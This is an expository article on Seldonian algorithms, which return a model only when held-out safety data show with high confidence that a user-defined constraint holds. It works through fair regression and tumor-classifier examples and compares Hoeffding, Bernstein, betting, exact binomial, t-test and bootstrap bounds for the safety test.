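# Seldonian Algorithms and High-Confidence Safety Constraints in Machine Learning

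## What does a Seldonian algorithm guarantee?

A Seldonian algorithm is a learning algorithm whose designer has proved a limit on how often it will return an unacceptable model. The user supplies a measure of the behavior to avoid, such as the frequency of dangerously low blood sugar under an insulin-dosing rule, and the highest probability of failure they will accept. The algorithm learns from data much as others do, but it returns a model only if the data give enough evidence that the behavior stays within the acceptable range. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced the term in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, November 2019) and built examples for regression, classification and reinforcement learning (learning to make sequences of decisions).

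Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Philip Thomas explained the choice in *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, UMass Amherst's news release on the paper. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics demand certainty, and robots that obey them freeze because they can never be certain that no human will come to harm. Seldon avoids this problem by reasoning about safety in probabilities.

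The idea behind Seldonian algorithms predates the name. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) described a reinforcement learning algorithm for which the user picks a performance floor and a probability δ. The algorithm returns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that falls below the floor with probability at most δ. The paper tested it on two small standard problems and on a digital marketing task with data from a Fortune 20 company. The algorithm could guard only against poor performance on the quantity it was maximizing. A 2017 preprint by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, let the user supply other measures of bad behavior and gave the framework its present form. The *Science* version, first submitted in November 2016 and accepted almost three years later, added two authors and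 a set of classification experiments. *TAME* (2026), a paper on systems that improve themselves in repeated steps, also presents Seldonian algorithms as the 2015 design extended to any set of stated constraints.

### Why nobody can rule out the bad models beforehand

In ordinary machine learning, the designer chooses a set of possible models, Θ, and an objective f that scores each of them. The algorithm looks for

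θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ.

In linear regression, θ might be a slope and an intercept, and f(θ) might be the negative of the mean squared error over the whole population. The algorithm has only a sample of that population, so it uses the sample to estimate f and maximizes the estimate.

A user can try to forbid a behavior in two ways. The first is to remove the bad models from Θ and search among the rest, but this requires knowing which models are bad. If a neural network steers a robot, nobody can tell from its weights whether the robot will eventually injure someone. The second is to add a penalty for the behavior to the objective f. The user must then decide how heavily to weigh the penalty against accuracy, and even a heavy penalty may not prevent the behavior, because a model can look harmless on a small sample and still do harm in the population.

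It does not take a robot to run into this. Thomas and colleagues constructed a case with a single straight line, which predicts a job applicant's aptitude Y from a résumé score X. Half the applicants belong to group A, where aptitude follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and half to group B, where the mean is −1. The résumé score equals the true aptitude plus standard normal noise. As a measure of discrimination they took the difference between the groups' average prediction errors:

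d(θ) = E[prediction − Y | group A] − E[prediction − Y | group B].

They generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each and fitted a least-squares line to each set. The average value of d was −0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. More data would not help, because even with an unlimited sample the fitted line is ŷ = 2x/3. That line underrates group A by a third of a point on average, predicting 2/3 when the true average is 1, and overrates group B by the same amount, predicting −2/3 when the true average is −1.

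The disparity comes from the objective. Minimizing squared error pulls predictions toward the overall mean, which favors whichever group averages below it. The usual causes are absent, since the groups are equal in size, the records are accurate, and the line never uses the group label. A user with statistical training might work this out, but most would not. Even those who did could not list the lines for which |d(θ)| is small, because d depends on the full distribution of applicants and the user has only 1,000 records. Thomas and colleagues could compute d only because they had invented the population.

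### A constraint on the algorithm

In this framework, the user defines a constraint function g such that g(θ) > 0 means model θ is unacceptable. For the résumé line, the user could choose g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε, where ε is the largest gap they will tolerate. The user can write this formula without knowing its value for any particular line.

Next comes a change in what counts as random. Let D stand for the whole training set, regarded as one random draw from all the training sets that the same process could have produced. In the regression example the records inside D are independent and identically distributed: each comes from the same population, and none influences another. An algorithm a is a function that takes a data set and gives back a model. (If it uses random numbers along the way, they count as part of D.) Since D is random, so is the model a(D), and so is its amount of bad behavior,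 g(a(D)). The behavioral constraint is

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With several such constraints, each with its own g and δ, the designer faces what Thomas and colleagues call a Seldonian optimization problem:

arg max f(a), over all algorithms a under consideration,
subject to Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i = 1, …, n.

This looks like the earlier problem with constraints added, except that the search is over algorithms. The objective f scores an algorithm, for instance by the expected accuracy of the models it produces, and the constraints restrict which algorithms the designer may offer. A computer solves the ordinary problem each time somebody trains a model, whereas the designer has to address the Seldonian problem beforehand, without having seen the user's data.

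Finding the best algorithm in this sense is generally intractable, so a Seldonian algorithm does not have to be optimal. It must satisfy all the behavioral constraints, but it only has to be designed to perform well on f. If the argument that it satisfies the constraints relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average of finitely many records is exactly normally distributed, the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian and its guarantee is approximate.

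The guarantee applies to each constraint separately, so two constraints with δ = 5% each are only guaranteed to hold together with probability at least 90%. A user who needs a joint guarantee can combine them into one constraint, as Thomas and colleagues suggested in the 2017 preprint, using a function that equals 0 when a model meets both requirements and 1 otherwise.

Moving the constraint from models to algorithms also shifts work from the user to the designer, which was the framework's stated aim. People who apply machine learning in medicine or hiring are experts in those fields, but often not in statistics. *AI Safety*, the UMass Amherst group's overview of its research, says that when a system misbehaves, one should ask how a better-designed algorithm would have let the user avoid the outcome before asking what the user did wrong. The user specifies g and δ. The designer decides what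 kinds of g the algorithm can accept, gives the user a way to express them, and proves that the constraint will hold. Thomas and colleagues concede that this makes the designer's job harder.

However, the transfer is incomplete. A typical g is an average over the population from which D came, so someone on the user's side must judge whether that population resembles the one where the model will be used. The user must also identify the behavior to forbid.

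### What the probability refers to

A tumor classifier shows how easily two different numbers run together. Suppose that a hospital will accept a miss rate, the share of malignant tumors that the classifier labels benign, of at most 0.1%. Thomas and colleagues use this limit as an illustration; let the hospital also choose δ = 5%. Then

g(θ) = Pr( θ labels the tumor benign | the tumor is malignant ) − 0.001.

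Any given classifier has a fixed miss rate, even if nobody knows it, so it either meets the 0.1% limit or doesn't. Chance enters through the training data. Imagine 1,000 hospitals that draw patients from the same population, each of which collects its own training set and runs the same Seldonian algorithm. The constraint means that one should expect at most about 50 of these training sets, or 5%, to produce a classifier that misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumors. The other hospitals get a classifier within the limit or, where the evidence is too thin, no classifier at all. A classifier within the limit would miss, on average, at most 10 of every 10,000 malignant tumors.

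Thomas and colleagues compare their guarantee to those of "probably approximately correct" learning theory, which also hold with high probability over the random draw of the training data. Confidence intervals work the same way. A 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure succeeds over many repetitions, not the chance that one particular result is correct.

The common misreading is that the classifier will misbehave 5% of the time. A classifier that missed 5% of malignant tumors would miss 500 in 10,000, fifty times the hospital's limit, and the constraint exists to make such a classifier an unlikely result. Loose phrasing invites the mistake, sometimes from the framework's own authors. The overview from UMass Amherst describes δ as a cap on the probability that the algorithms "produce undesirable behavior", which a reader can easily take to mean behavior in daily use. Prinster,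 Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, give as a sample constraint "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%", although they state the guarantee correctly a few lines later. Writing one probability inside the other removes the doubt. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, part of the group's tutorial, does this for a user who wants a new model to cause an undesirable outcome U no more often than the current model, θ_cur:

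Pr( Pr(U | a(D)) ≤ Pr(U | θ_cur) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probabilities concern what a model does once in use. The outer one concerns which model the training data happen to yield.

Read strictly, the constraint also doesn't limit how high the miss rate can be when a model exceeds the 0.1% limit. The miss rate in the unlucky hospitals could be 0.2% or 60%, and the constraint would still hold. It therefore implies only that the average miss rate across all 1,000 hospitals is at most about 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1%. Prinster and colleagues work with a guarantee of the other type, which bounds the average loss directly but allows occasional violations of the limit. They judge that neither type dominates the other, and a hospital's choice depends on whether it is more concerned about getting a bad classifier or about a high average loss.

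The chance that a classifier already in use is bad can be higher than δ, because δ limits the chance that a training run returns a bad classifier, and some runs return none. Suppose that 900 of the hospitals get no classifier, 50 get a good one and 50 get a bad one. The failure rate is 5%, so the constraint holds, yet half of the classifiers in use are unacceptable. In general, the share of bad models among those returned can be as high as δ divided by the share of training runs that return a model. The example is extreme, but the definition allows it.

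### Two formulations that fail

Constraining the algorithm is an indirect way to require a safe model, and Thomas and colleagues first considered two approaches that were more direct. S denotes the set of acceptable models.

The simplest formulation, maximizing f(θ) subject to Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, can't be used directly because S, the set of safe models, is unknown. Here θ is a particular model that either belongs to S or does not, so the probability is 0 or 1 and the constraint reduces to θ ∈ S.

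A natural repair is to replace the probability with a degree of belief B based on the data: maximize f(θ) subject to B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ, where B might come from a likelihood or a confidence bound. Thomas and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the set of permitted models now depends on random data, although the designer's goals are not random. This seems more a matter of taste than a defect. The second is serious. Each model may have only a probability δ of looking safe when it is not, but the algorithm searches through all of them. By Boole's inequality (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances), the probability of ending up with an unsafe model can reach min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of models.

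A search might consider 20 unacceptable models, each of which wrongly passes the safety test on δ = 5% of data sets. If no two pass on the same data set, every data set has one that passes. If the errors are independent, at least one passes on 64% of data sets. When harm and performance go together, the unacceptable models may also score best on f, and the search will then choose one of them whenever one passes.

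The objection does not apply to a Bayesian who starts from a correct prior. The posterior probability already takes all the data into account, so however widely the Bayesian searches, the chosen model will be safe with probability at least 1 − δ on average over the populations the prior allows for. But a Seldonian guarantee must hold for whichever population the user actually faces, and the Bayesian guarantee may not, because it depends on the prior and holds only on average.

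Thomas and colleagues noted in 2015 that testing two policies on the same data, each with error probability δ, can raise the chance of approving a bad one to 2δ. To avoid this, they first chose a single candidate and then tested it on data set aside for that purpose. Later Seldonian algorithms use the same approach.

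## How does the algorithm decide whether to return a model?

The usual Seldonian design follows the 2015 algorithm in testing a single candidate on separate data. Other designs are possible. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the group behind the framework, warns against taking this one for "the" Seldonian algorithm. It has four steps:

1. Split the data set D into candidate data D₁ and safety data D₂.
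2. Candidate selection: use D₁ to choose one model, the candidate θ_c.
3. Safety test: use D₂ to compute an upper confidence bound U on g(θ_c), meaning a number that is at least g(θ_c) with probability 1 − δ or more.
4. If U ≤ 0, return θ_c. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

Suppose the hospital with the tumor classifier now wants false alarms, which are benign tumors labeled malignant, to make up at most 10% of all the tumors the classifier examines. Then g(θ) is the false-alarm rate minus 0.10. The hospital puts 1,000 of its 5,000 records into D₁ and the other 4,000 into D₂, and again chooses δ = 0.05. The safety test runs the candidate on the records in D₂ and scores each one 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The average score is the observed false-alarm rate.

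To get from the observed rate to a bound on the true rate, the test can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent values within a known range, whatever their distribution. For m values in a range of width b, it adds this margin to the average:

b √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With b = 1, m = 4,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996 / 8,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

| False alarms in 4,000 records | Observed rate | Upper bound on the true rate | Output |
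|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.5% | 9.4% | The classifier |
| 340 | 8.5% | 10.4% | NSF |

A classifier passes if it raises at most 322 false alarms. One with 340 fails, even though its observed rate is below 10% and its true rate probably is too. NSF therefore means only that the test couldn't confirm from 4,000 records, with the confidence the hospital asked for, that the classifier stays within the limit. It would have passed with a less conservative bound than Hoeffding's. If the hospital had several constraints, the test would compute a bound for each from the same D₂, and the algorithm would return the classifier only if every bound was at or below zero.

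### Why the guarantee holds

For any fixed D₁, candidate selection produces one particular model, and D₂ is a fresh sample that played no part in choosing it. The upper confidence bound is therefore as valid as it would be for a model chosen in advance, so the probability that U falls below g(θ_c) is at most δ. Since this is true for every D₁, it is also true overall.

Now suppose that the algorithm returns an unacceptable model. The output cannot be NSF, which counts as acceptable by definition, so it must be θ_c. The algorithm returns θ_c only if U ≤ 0, and θ_c is unacceptable only if g(θ_c) > 0. Both can be true only if U lies below g(θ_c), which means that the bound has failed. In symbols:

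Pr( g(a(D)) > 0 ) = Pr( U ≤ 0 < g(θ_c) ) ≤ Pr( U < g(θ_c) ) ≤ δ.

For the hospital, the algorithm can return a classifier whose true false-alarm rate is 11% only if the rate measured on the 4,000 test records is, by chance, almost three percentage points too low.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives the same argument for an algorithm that trains language models to be helpful within a limit on harmfulness. One line of the proof concludes that the candidate itself is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ. This does not follow, and the guarantee holds without it. Even if candidate selection picked an unacceptable model every time, the algorithm would return one on at most a fraction δ of data sets and return NSF on the rest.

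The proof holds whether the candidate came from a careful search, a guess, or a vendor, as long as nobody used D₂ to produce it. A designer can therefore improve candidate selection without proving the guarantee again. The kind of model hardly matters either. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes software that applies this design to any parametric model, from linear regression to deep neural networks.

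The proof assumes that the records in the safety data, D₂, are independent draws from the population that the constraint refers to, and that the bound is valid for them. Small choices in the code can violate these assumptions. The example program in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* splits the records in their stored order, without shuffling them. This is harmless if the order is arbitrary, but if a hospital stores its records by date, D₂ will contain only the most recent patients.

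### Why the test needs its own data

The algorithm sets aside 4,000 of the 5,000 records because using all of them both to choose a model and to test it would bring back the problem with the belief-based formulation. If any model that looks acceptable can be returned, the probability of failure can reach min{1, δ|Θ|}.

A classifier could store all 5,000 records, repeat the correct label for any tumor it has stored, and label every other tumor malignant. It would raise no false alarms on the stored records, so Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of 1.7% on its false-alarm rate, far below the limit. But it would raise a false alarm for every benign tumor in new patients. If Θ includes models flexible enough to memorize the data, a search can find a classifier like this for any data set it receives. The failure rate then reaches its maximum of 100%, although the hospital chose δ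 = 5%. If the classifier had stored only the 1,000 records in D₁, its false alarms would have shown up on the other 4,000.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and in their 2017 preprint Thomas and colleagues gave it as the reason for splitting the data. If D₂ influences the choice of θ_c, the first step of the proof fails, because a bound that holds for any model named in advance need not hold for the model that the search picked.

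The problem can also return after a proper split if the hospital gets NSF, trains another classifier and tests it on the same 4,000 records, because this is a second comparison. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives the failure probability after k such attempts as at most min{1, kδ}.

Instead of splitting the data, an algorithm can test k models on all of it, each with error probability δ/k, so that the total error probability stays within δ. For k = 1,000 and 5,000 records, Hoeffding's margin is 3.1 points, compared with 1.9 points for a single candidate tested on 4,000 records. With these record counts, the correction gives a smaller margin than the split only if k is at most 2, although it does let the search use every record. Dividing δ by the number of models does not help when the model is a straight line, because its slope and intercept can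 take infinitely many values.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, argue that both approaches do badly when there are many candidates and the effects are small compared with the noise, which is common in experiments run by technology companies. A policy that looks acceptable on the first part of a split often fails on the second, and the margins after a correction are often too wide to certify anything useful. Their method uses the whole data set both to select a policy and to certify it. It requires the selection to be stable, so that no single record has much influence on which policy the algorithm picks. This limits how much the selection can depend on chance patterns, so an adjusted bound from the same data remains valid. On data about personalized text messages, the method detected policies that met its constraints up to 300% more often than the alternatives. However, it applies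 only to a finite list of policies and to data from experiments in which the probability of each treatment is known, so it doesn't replace the split for models in general.

There is also no settled way to divide the data. Using more of it for the safety test narrows the margin but leaves less for choosing a good candidate. The program in *Safety Test* uses 40% for candidate selection and 60% for the test, a split UMass Amherst calls "an arbitrary choice". A tutorial on the toolkit's website, Seldonian ML, uses the same split. For the hospital, moving from 20/80 to 40/60 would double the candidate data and widen the margin from 1.9 to 2.2 points.

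### Predicting the outcome of the test

The guarantee holds for any candidate, but a poorly chosen one leads the algorithm to return NSF. The model that scores best on the objective f often fails the test. In the résumé example, the least-squares line has a gap of about −0.67 between the groups. If the user tolerates a gap of at most 0.1 in either direction, an algorithm that always submits this line will almost always return NSF when it has plenty of data, because the test will correctly reject the line.

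Candidate selection therefore looks for the best-scoring model among those it expects to pass. To predict the result of the test for a model θ, it computes the average and the spread of the estimates of g on D₁, but calculates the margin for the number of records in D₂:

predicted U(θ) = average on D₁ + margin for |D₂| records.

Taken at face value, the prediction is too optimistic. Suppose that a classifier has a false-alarm rate of 8% on the hospital's 1,000 candidate records. The predicted bound on its rate is 9.9%, so it should pass. But even if its true rate is exactly 8%, the expected number of false alarms in 4,000 records is 320 and the most it can raise and still pass is 322, so it will fail more than 40% of the time. The true rate is also likely to be above 8%. On 1,000 records, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 0.9 percentage points in either direction, and a search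 through many classifiers tends to pick one whose observed rate is low by chance. The bias is worst when the objective and the constraint conflict, for example when detecting more malignant tumors means raising more false alarms, because the best-scoring classifiers are then the ones that barely meet the constraint on D₁.

The remedy is to overestimate the bound on purpose. UMass Amherst doubles the margin in the prediction, which it calls "a hack", and keeps the ordinary margin in the safety test. If the hospital doubled its Hoeffding margin this way, candidate selection would consider only classifiers with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.1% on D₁. Even if the chosen classifier's true rate were 7%, the classifier would pass the safety test more than 99% of the time.

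Overestimating excludes some accurate models that would have passed. The right amount depends on the problem, and designers have set it by trial and error. Chittepu and colleagues add four times the margin for a training batch to twice the margin for the safety data, because these factors gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness in their experiments. A bad choice of factor affects how often the algorithm returns a model and how well that model performs, but it cannot raise the failure rate above δ.

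### Non-discriminatory linear regression

Thomas and colleagues combine these pieces in an algorithm called non-discriminatory linear regression (NDLR). It looks for a line with a small mean squared error under the constraint from the résumé example, which limits the gap d(θ) between the groups' average prediction errors to ε. It uses 20% of the data for candidate selection and 80% for the safety test.

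The safety test needs independent estimates of d(θ). NDLR gets them by pairing the first applicant from group A with the first from group B, the second with the second, and so on until one group runs out. For each pair it subtracts one prediction error from the other:

Zᵢ = (prediction − aptitude, for applicant i in A) − (prediction − aptitude, for applicant i in B).

The average of these differences estimates d(θ). The constraint limits the absolute value of the gap, so the gap must lie between −ε and ε. NDLR therefore applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the Zᵢ and once to their negatives, using δ/2 each time. It returns the line if the larger of the two bounds is at most ε.

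The published NDLR pseudocode uses the range of a single prediction error in Hoeffding's formula, but the difference between two errors can span twice that range. An implementation needs the wider range, or the margin will be too small for the guarantee to hold.

Candidate selection has to keep the search among lines that it expects to pass, although common optimization methods do not handle constraints of this kind. NDLR solves this by changing the quantity to be minimized:

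- If the predicted bound is at most ε, the cost of a line is its mean squared error on D₁.
- Otherwise the cost is b² + (predicted bound − ε), where b is the largest possible size of a prediction error.

No line can have a mean squared error above b², so any line that NDLR predicts will fail has a higher cost than any line it predicts will pass. Among the lines predicted to fail, the cost decreases as the predicted bound approaches ε, which steers the search toward acceptable lines. UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* does the same with a fixed penalty of 100,000 in place of b². Its search starts from the least-squares line, which may well be predicted to fail, and if all such lines had the same cost, the search would have no indication of which way to move. This method takes more computation than ordinary least squares, and Thomas and colleagues say this could become a problem with very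 large data sets.

The version of NDLR in the 2017 preprint overestimates the bound by using a predicted margin √2 times the margin in the test. The supplement to the 2019 *Science* paper also describes its prediction as conservative, but its printed formula has the same margin as the test.

A variant called QNDLR, which Thomas and colleagues later applied to student grades, replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test. QNDLR calculates its margin by dividing the standard deviation of the Zᵢ by √m and multiplying the result by a factor from the t-distribution. It doubles this margin during candidate selection. QNDLR is only quasi-Seldonian because the t-test assumes that the average of the Zᵢ is normally distributed.

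### What No Solution Found assumes

Without the output "No Solution Found" (NSF), some problems might have no Seldonian algorithm. Given only a handful of applicants, no method of fitting a line can keep the gap between the groups below a small ε with 95% probability in every population the applicants might come from. Thomas and colleagues therefore add NSF to the set of possible outputs and define g(NSF) ≤ 0 for every constraint. A Seldonian algorithm then always exists, because one that ignores the data and always returns NSF satisfies every constraint. That algorithm is useless, and a sensible objective f gives it a low score, so designers still have to find one that returns NSF less often.

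Some constraints are impossible to meet with any amount of data. Suppose a user of the résumé model wants both groups to have similar average prediction errors and similar average predictions. A prediction equals the true aptitude plus the prediction error, so the gap in average predictions minus the gap in average errors equals the gap in average aptitude, which is 2 in this example. No line can bring both gaps below 1. A Seldonian algorithm given both constraints with a small ε should return NSF with high probability. Thomas and colleagues count this ability to return no model as an advantage over methods that always return one.

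UMass Amherst attributes NSF to conflicting constraints or insufficient data, but an unlucky or badly chosen candidate can also cause it. The output is the same in each case, so the user cannot tell from NSF alone whether more data would help.

Defining NSF as acceptable makes sense if the user already has a way of making decisions and can keep using it. Chittepu and colleagues assume that NSF is safe and leave the final decision to the practitioner, who may go back to the base model. Whether the assumption is true depends on the constraint. In the diabetes application, a new insulin policy must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar compared with the current policy. Keeping the current policy leaves the prevalence unchanged, so g is exactly 0 and NSF does satisfy the constraint. The hospital's limit of 10%, however, doesn't refer to current practice. If the doctors' present procedure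 raises false alarms on 15% of tumors, patients still face that rate after NSF, yet the outcome counts as a success under the behavioral constraint.

Other applications have no existing method to fall back on. A clinic that faces a new disease may have no established treatment, and withholding treatment is itself a decision that can harm patients. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the Seldonian formulation may not be viable where someone must make a decision other than NSF.

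Thomas and colleagues do not accept that a user in this position should train an ordinary model without constraints. They mention an intermediate option that reverses the burden of proof by returning a model unless the available data show, with high confidence, that it is unacceptable. Nobody could then use those data to prove negligence. With the hospital's 4,000 test records, the original test rejects a classifier once its observed false-alarm rate exceeds about 8.1%, while the weaker rule would reject it only above 11.9%. The weaker rule can return a model with any amount of data, but with few records it would accept almost any model, and Thomas and colleagues do not consider its guarantees satisfying.

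The fallback may be a model from another company. Prinster and colleagues observe that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that a third party has already trained. The hospital could submit a vendor's classifier to the safety test as its candidate, since the proof allows any candidate that is independent of the safety data. But if the classifier fails, the test provides no way to make it safer, and a hospital with no other procedure would have to use it without a guarantee or do without it.

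## Which confidence bound should the safety test use?

With Hoeffding's inequality, the hospital's safety test rejects a classifier that raises 340 false alarms in 4,000 records, but it would accept that classifier with any of the other bounds discussed below. The Seldonian guarantee holds with any valid upper confidence bound, and a tighter one lets the algorithm return more models from the same data. Some popular bounds are tight partly because they are not quite valid, and how much this matters depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

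To compare the bounds, suppose the safety data contain m = 1,000 records, the candidate model produces violations on 10 of them, and δ = 0.05. For each record, Z is 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average Z̄ is 1%.

### Bounds that hold for any data in a known range

Hoeffding's inequality gives

Z̄ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ) = 1% + 3.87% = 4.87%.

The margin would be the same if half the records were violations, even though the average of 1,000 records would then fluctuate about five times as much. Hoeffding's formula has to cover that worst case because it depends on the range of the data but not on their variance.

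The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil (2009) published in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, uses the sample variance s² as well:

Z̄ + √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / m ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)) = 1% + 0.86% + 0.86% = 2.72%.

The formula has ln(2/δ) where Hoeffding's has ln(1/δ) because the proof has to bound both the variance and the mean, and the two bounds share the allowed error, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so it matters less as the data grow. The bound works best when the values vary little compared with their range. If half the records were violations, it would be looser than Hoeffding's at any sample size.

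Yes/no outcomes don't require a general inequality, because the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 bound is the violation rate p at which the probability of 10 or fewer violations in 1,000 records is exactly 5%, which gives p = 1.69%. Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, but its true error probability is usually a little below δ because violations come in whole numbers.

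Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take a different approach, which works for any values between 0 and 1. To test whether the true mean could be some number q, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, record by record, that the values will turn out lower than q. After each record the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(q − Z),

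where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the record and small enough that the gambler can never go into debt. If the mean really is q, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 1/δ = 20 dollars is at most 5%. A gambler who does reach 20 dollars has therefore produced evidence against q. The upper confidence bound is the largest q that survives its own game. For example, suppose that none of the 1,000 records is a violation and that q = 0.3%. The largest possible bet multiplies the money by 1/0.997 each time, and the gambler ends up with $20.18, which rules out 0.3%.

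The result depends on how the gambler bets. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds are themselves special cases of this scheme, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out, and better betting strategies give tighter bounds. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the bets as the data come in, so their bound for 10 violations would depend on where in the sequence the violations fall. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*, removed this dependence. They proved that one may pick the best constant bet after seeing all the data and still use the threshold 1/δ, provided that the sample size was fixed in advance. For yes/no data this means finding the q above Z̄ that solves

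m [ Z̄ ln(Z̄/q) + (1 − Z̄) ln( (1 − Z̄)/(1 − q) ) ] = ln(1/δ),

which for 10 violations in 1,000 gives 1.98%.

That is looser than the exact bound. But unlike the other bounds here, the original version of betting stays valid if the user checks it after every record and stops whenever they like, because the gambler is unlikely *ever* to reach 20 dollars. A hospital whose candidate fails could collect more records and continue the same test, as long as it keeps the same classifier.

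### Student's t and the bootstrap

Student's t-test gives the smallest bound of the formulas so far:

Z̄ + t s/√m = 1% + 1.646 × 0.0995/√1000 = 1.52%,

where t is the 95th percentile of the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It would be valid if Z̄ were normally distributed, which is never exactly true of an average of zeros and ones. The central limit theorem says only that the approximation improves as m grows.

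The percentile bootstrap uses simulation instead of the formula. It draws many samples of 1,000 records, with replacement, from the original 1,000 and computes the violation rate in each. The bound is the 95th percentile of these rates, here 1.5%. This method assumes that the original sample represents the population well.

Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, list Student's t and the common forms of the bootstrap among the methods known to fail for some distributions. They cite the usual rule that 30 observations are enough for the t-test, and give a log-normal example in which the distribution of the sample mean is still visibly skewed with 80 observations.

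The table compares the bounds on three data sets. The last column is for the hospital, which accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. It shows the most false alarms a classifier could raise in 4,000 records and still pass the safety test.

| Bound | Valid for | 10 violations in 1,000 | 0 violations in 1,000 | False alarms allowed in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Any values in a known range | 4.87% | 3.87% | 322 |
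| Empirical Bernstein | Any values in a known range | 2.72% | 0.86% | 343 |
| Betting, best constant bet | Any values in a known range | 1.98% | 0.30% | 354 |
| Exact binomial | Yes/no outcomes | 1.69% | 0.30% | 368 |
| Student's t | Approximate | 1.52% | 0% | 369 |
| Percentile bootstrap | Approximate | 1.5% | 0% | about 370 |

In the hospital's case, the t-test has almost no advantage over the exact bound, which doesn't assume normality. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate just above 10% would pass the t-test about 5.3% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that δ allows.

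### What goes wrong when the harm is rare

The zeros in the fourth column are a more serious problem. Suppose a user will accept a certain harm in at most 0.05% of cases, and the candidate model causes it in 0.1%. The chance that 1,000 safety records contain no violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test's upper bound is zero and the model passes. A single violation would raise the bound to 0.26%, and the model would fail. The t-test therefore approves this model 36.8% of the time, more than seven times as often as δ allows. If the model's true rate were just above the limit, it would pass 61% of the time.

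The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling 1,000 zeros gives only zeros. The exact bound is 0.30%, well above the limit, so the algorithm returns NSF.

After 1,000 harmless records, no method with valid 95% confidence can report an upper bound below about 0.30%. If a model's true violation rate is just under 0.2991%, the probability of 1,000 harmless records is slightly above 5%. A method that reported an upper bound below that rate after such a run would therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time. For the same reason, 1,000 harmless records can't justify an upper bound of zero.

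Whether the t-test is safe depends less on the number of records than on how many violations a model right at the limit would be expected to produce. In the hospital's test that number is 400, and the t-test is nearly correct. With a limit of 0.05% and 6,000 records, it is 3. The t-test would then pass a model with zero violations or one, and a model just over the limit would produce that few about 20% of the time. A user who worries about a rare but severe harm faces this problem even with thousands of records.

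### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

A safety test based on Student's t or the bootstrap gives only an approximate guarantee, so an algorithm that uses one is quasi-Seldonian. The most general algorithm in the 2019 supplement by Thomas and colleagues is quasi-Seldonian. The user supplies a function that turns each record into an unbiased estimate of g, and the safety test applies Student's t to the estimates. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, Student's t does not require the user to supply a range for the estimates.

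Thomas and colleagues defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms mainly on practical grounds. Bounds that hold for every distribution tend to be overly conservative, so a truly Seldonian algorithm may need more data than is available. They consider quasi-Seldonian algorithms a good compromise between truly Seldonian algorithms and those that return a model unless the data show it to be unacceptable. They add that t-tests and bootstrap bounds are common in science, including high-risk medical research.

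The comparison with medicine supports the t-test where the outcome is common or the measurements are roughly symmetric. It gives much less support for rare harms, where the approximation is least accurate, and preventing rare harms is one of the main reasons to want a safety test. The argument from data is strong against Hoeffding's inequality, which in the hospital's case allows 47 fewer false alarms than the t-test, but weak against the exact bound, which allows only one fewer.

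Thomas and colleagues warn that a user may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and that a researcher could propose an algorithm whose assumptions are so bad that using it would be irresponsible. They ask researchers to state their assumptions clearly, and their pseudocode for QNDLR, the t-test version of their regression algorithm, begins with its assumptions.

Thomas and colleagues also warn designers against removing the "quasi" by declaring that an algorithm is only for problems in which the relevant average is normally distributed. The proof would then be correct, and the algorithm would technically be Seldonian. But real averages are only approximately normal, so the guarantee would apply to almost none of the problems on which people use the algorithm.

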